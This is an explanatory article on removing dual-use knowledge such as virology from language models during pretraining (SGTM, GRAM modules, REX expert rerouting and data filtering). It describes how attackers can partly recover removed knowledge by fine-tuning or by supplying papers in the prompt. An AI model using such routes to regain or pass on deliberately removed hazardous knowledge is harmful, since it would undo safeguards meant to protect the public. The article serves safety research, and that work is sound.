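The main test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The team reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. However, the model trained with SGTM learned general knowledge about 6% more slowly.

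The researchers tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The dataset contained about 137 million biology tokens, so 92 million is two thirds of that amount. This is strong evidence that SGTM did more than hide the knowledge. However, some of the resistance to relearning may come from the SGTM model being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an undertrained weak-filter model of similar general ability, the two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

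### One general batch and one virology batch

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which separate several. The work came from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every MLP layer, alongside the general MLP. The layer computes:

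*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢEᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

Here *h*ᵢₙ is the input to the layer, Eᵢ is one of the MLPs, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if that MLP is on and 0 if it is off. E₁ is the general MLP, so *m*₁ is always 1. If the general MLP outputs (2, 1) and the virology module outputs (1, 3), the layer outputs (3, 4) with the module on and (2, 1) with it off.

In the dual-use experiment, the four modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Each training batch contains one kind of text. When it is ordinary web text, the general MLPs, the attention blocks and the other shared weights all process it and learn. Every module is off in 80% of these batches, but in the rest one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, which helps the model handle general text well whether or not a module is on.

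The next batch contains virology papers, so the general weights and the virology module run while the other three modules stay off. Training always updates the virology module. It updates the general weights with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise freezes them for that batch, although they still contribute to the prediction.

| Part of the model | General batch | Virology batch |
|---|---|---|
| General MLPs, attention and other shared weights | Run and learn | Run; learn half the time, frozen otherwise |
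| Virology module | Runs and learns in 5% of batches, otherwise off | Runs and learns |
| Each of the other three modules | Runs and learns in 5% of batches, otherwise off | Off and unchanged |

After training, a developer can switch off the virology module or delete its weights (about 49 million in a model with 800 million parameters). The general weights keep whatever they learned from the virology batches and from any virology in the general text.

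### How much the general weights should learn

Letting the general weights learn from virology text is useful because a virology paper also contains ordinary language, reasoning and basic science. If only the module can learn from the paper, removing the module also removes what the model learned about these.

In the earlier example, the general weights contributed 2 and another 3 was needed. If the general weights learn from only half the batches, they gain about half as much as the module, so their contribution rises to 3 and the module's rises to 2. Deleting the module then leaves 3, compared with 2 under complete freezing and 3.5 under ordinary training.

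Roland and colleagues measured this trade-off on children's stories, where each module held one topic, such as alien encounters. They used a score called the compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If, after a module is deleted, the model predicts alien stories as well as the ordinary model did 70% of the way through its training, the ratio is 0.7. Developers want a high ratio on the topics they keep and a low ratio on those they remove.

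| Probability that general weights learn from a topic batch | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, then relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Raising the probability improved everything the team wanted to keep, but made removal weaker and easier to reverse. They recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

Even with no learning in the general weights, the score on the removed topic was still 0.69. Most of what helps a model predict an alien story is ordinary English, which it can learn from other stories. The model's writing shows the removal more clearly. Given the start of a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the module on and about tiny robots in the fields with it off.

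### One training run and sixteen configurations

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million parameters. Its training data contained about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens on each of the four dual-use subjects. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five models trained on filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each.

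GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect after fine-tuning. The five filtered models together took five times as much training computation as the single GRAM model.

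Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 configurations. A provider could run the model with only general knowledge for most customers, and switch on the cybersecurity module for a security company or the virology module for a biosecurity laboratory. With all four modules on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four together.

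A simpler method did almost as well as GRAM in the main test. The researchers trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. Like GRAM, this method matched filtering, and it used the same amount of compute as GRAM. But the adapters worked less well together, and performance fell on every subject when all four were on.

GRAM's other advantage appeared when the team removed half of the labels in a test with a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran and trained all the modules on it. After deletion, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA, which agrees with the earlier evidence for absorption. GRAM's score on general text was slightly lower (0.96 versus 0.99), and the team had to use much smaller modules to get good results.

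They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, using routing to remove unwanted behaviour from models with 8 billion parameters when the monitors that label the behaviour systematically miss some kinds of it.

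Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which the team attributes to a change in how they combined gradients from several batches. They ran the two largest sizes only once.

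Anthropic said in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it had not applied GRAM to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require pretraining from scratch, so they are of little use to a developer who already has a trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REX, which moves hazardous knowledge within a trained mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models in the study, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

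REX has four main steps:

1. In each layer, it finds the eight experts that the router chooses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the original ones, with the new experts unavailable. The router learns from both, and additional penalties push it to send hazardous text to the new experts.
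3. It deletes the new experts and uses RMU to clean up what remains.
4. It puts the new experts back for any further training, then deletes them again before the public release.

Jin and colleagues tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. These are the biology results for Qwen3.5, in percent.

| Model | Correct answers |
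|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 62.9 |
| REX, new experts deleted, then RMU cleanup | 32.4 |
| The cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 |
| REX after further training, new experts deleted | 42.8 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 |
| RMU alone after further training | 78.3 |

Before further training, RMU was the best of the nine unlearning methods in the comparison. Training on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers then raised RMU's score by 34 points and REX's by about 10.

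Deleting the new experts removed only part of the knowledge, and the model still answered 62.9% of the questions correctly until RMU removed the rest. But the new experts held much of the knowledge, because putting them back restored almost the original score. A control on another model, Intern-S2, also supports this. Deleting the new experts lowered its score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random original experts hardly changed it.

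REX resists relearning much better when a developer trains the model further than when someone tampers with a public copy. After further training with the new experts present, REX scored 42.8%, because the experts absorbed much of what the model relearned. When Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned model without them, its score rose to 63.0%. Someone who downloads the public model does not have these experts, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to what their fine-tuning could recover. Even that figure may be too low, because the training data left out life-science material.

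### Knowledge that does not separate

Jin and colleagues' results also show that removing a subject can damage knowledge of subjects that overlap with it, since REX removed some legitimate biology. On the MMLU exam questions, the cleaned Qwen3.5 model scored 77.2%, compared with 82.4% for the original. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the loss, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

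Overlap can also arise from how the network learns. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried to confine memorized stories to reserved neurons by letting repeated stories update only those neurons and all other text update only the rest. The model learned general language less well than usual, and deleting the reserved neurons made it even worse.

The second problem arises because the two parts come to rely on each other. Suppose a general text needs a score of 5 and the reserved neurons happen to add 1. The other weights then learn to supply only 4, so deleting the reserved neurons leaves the score at 4. GRAM reduces this problem by running most general batches with every module off. When Roland and colleagues instead ran a module in every general batch, deleting the modules lowered the compute ratio for general stories to 0.79.

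Even good training rules cannot separate knowledge that two tasks both need. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may need the same facts about how a virus infects cells, so deleting those facts to stop the attacker also makes the model less useful to the researcher. Anthropic describes this as an open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

### How hard the attacker tries

Whether a model resists relearning depends on how much data and computation the attacker has. In the GRAM tests, the attacker had about half a million tokens from each removed subject and could train on them repeatedly. Roland and colleagues describe this attacker as limited and expect a larger effort to recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

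They also kept the attack at half a million tokens as the models grew. That was about a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% of the virology text in the largest model's. Resistance therefore grew with model size at least partly because the attack became relatively weaker.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on such genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities.

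Filtering alone may not be the most resistant method available. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined it with training steps, repeated throughout pretraining, that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

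### Prediction and real tasks

The SGTM and GRAM results measure how well a model predicts the next token, which is only indirect evidence of whether it could help with a cyberattack. Prediction loss usually tracks ability on real tasks, but it is an average, so a model whose loss rises modestly could have either lost a crucial skill or kept it. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to give meaningful results. REX's multiple-choice scores are a more direct measure of dangerous ability, although answering a question correctly is still much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

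The compute ratio can also be misleading, because it compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out in their post on the research that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects removed from them. A large model without its virology module could therefore perform better on virology than a small model with one. The researchers also did not test how GRAM interacts with post-training, which could weaken the separation.

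### Finding or working out what is missing

A model can use knowledge that its weights don't contain. An attacker could paste virology papers into the prompt. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may regain missing abilities through tools such as online search. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be vulnerable to dangerous information in the prompt, and they recommend using SGTM as one of several layers of protection.

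A capable enough model might also work out the missing knowledge from general biology and chemistry. None of these experiments tests that possibility well. GRAM's largest model had 5 billion parameters and was not trained as an assistant, so even if it failed to reconstruct a subject, a frontier model that can reason for hours and run its own searches might still succeed.

In the discussion of Roland and colleagues' post on LessWrong, one commenter argued that removal would still be useful because an attacker would have to supply millions of tokens of virology or pay for the model to derive it, and a company running the model on its own servers could notice either. This argument is reasonable for a hosted model. If the weights are public, the attacker still has to supply the virology or pay to derive it, but nobody is monitoring the prompts.
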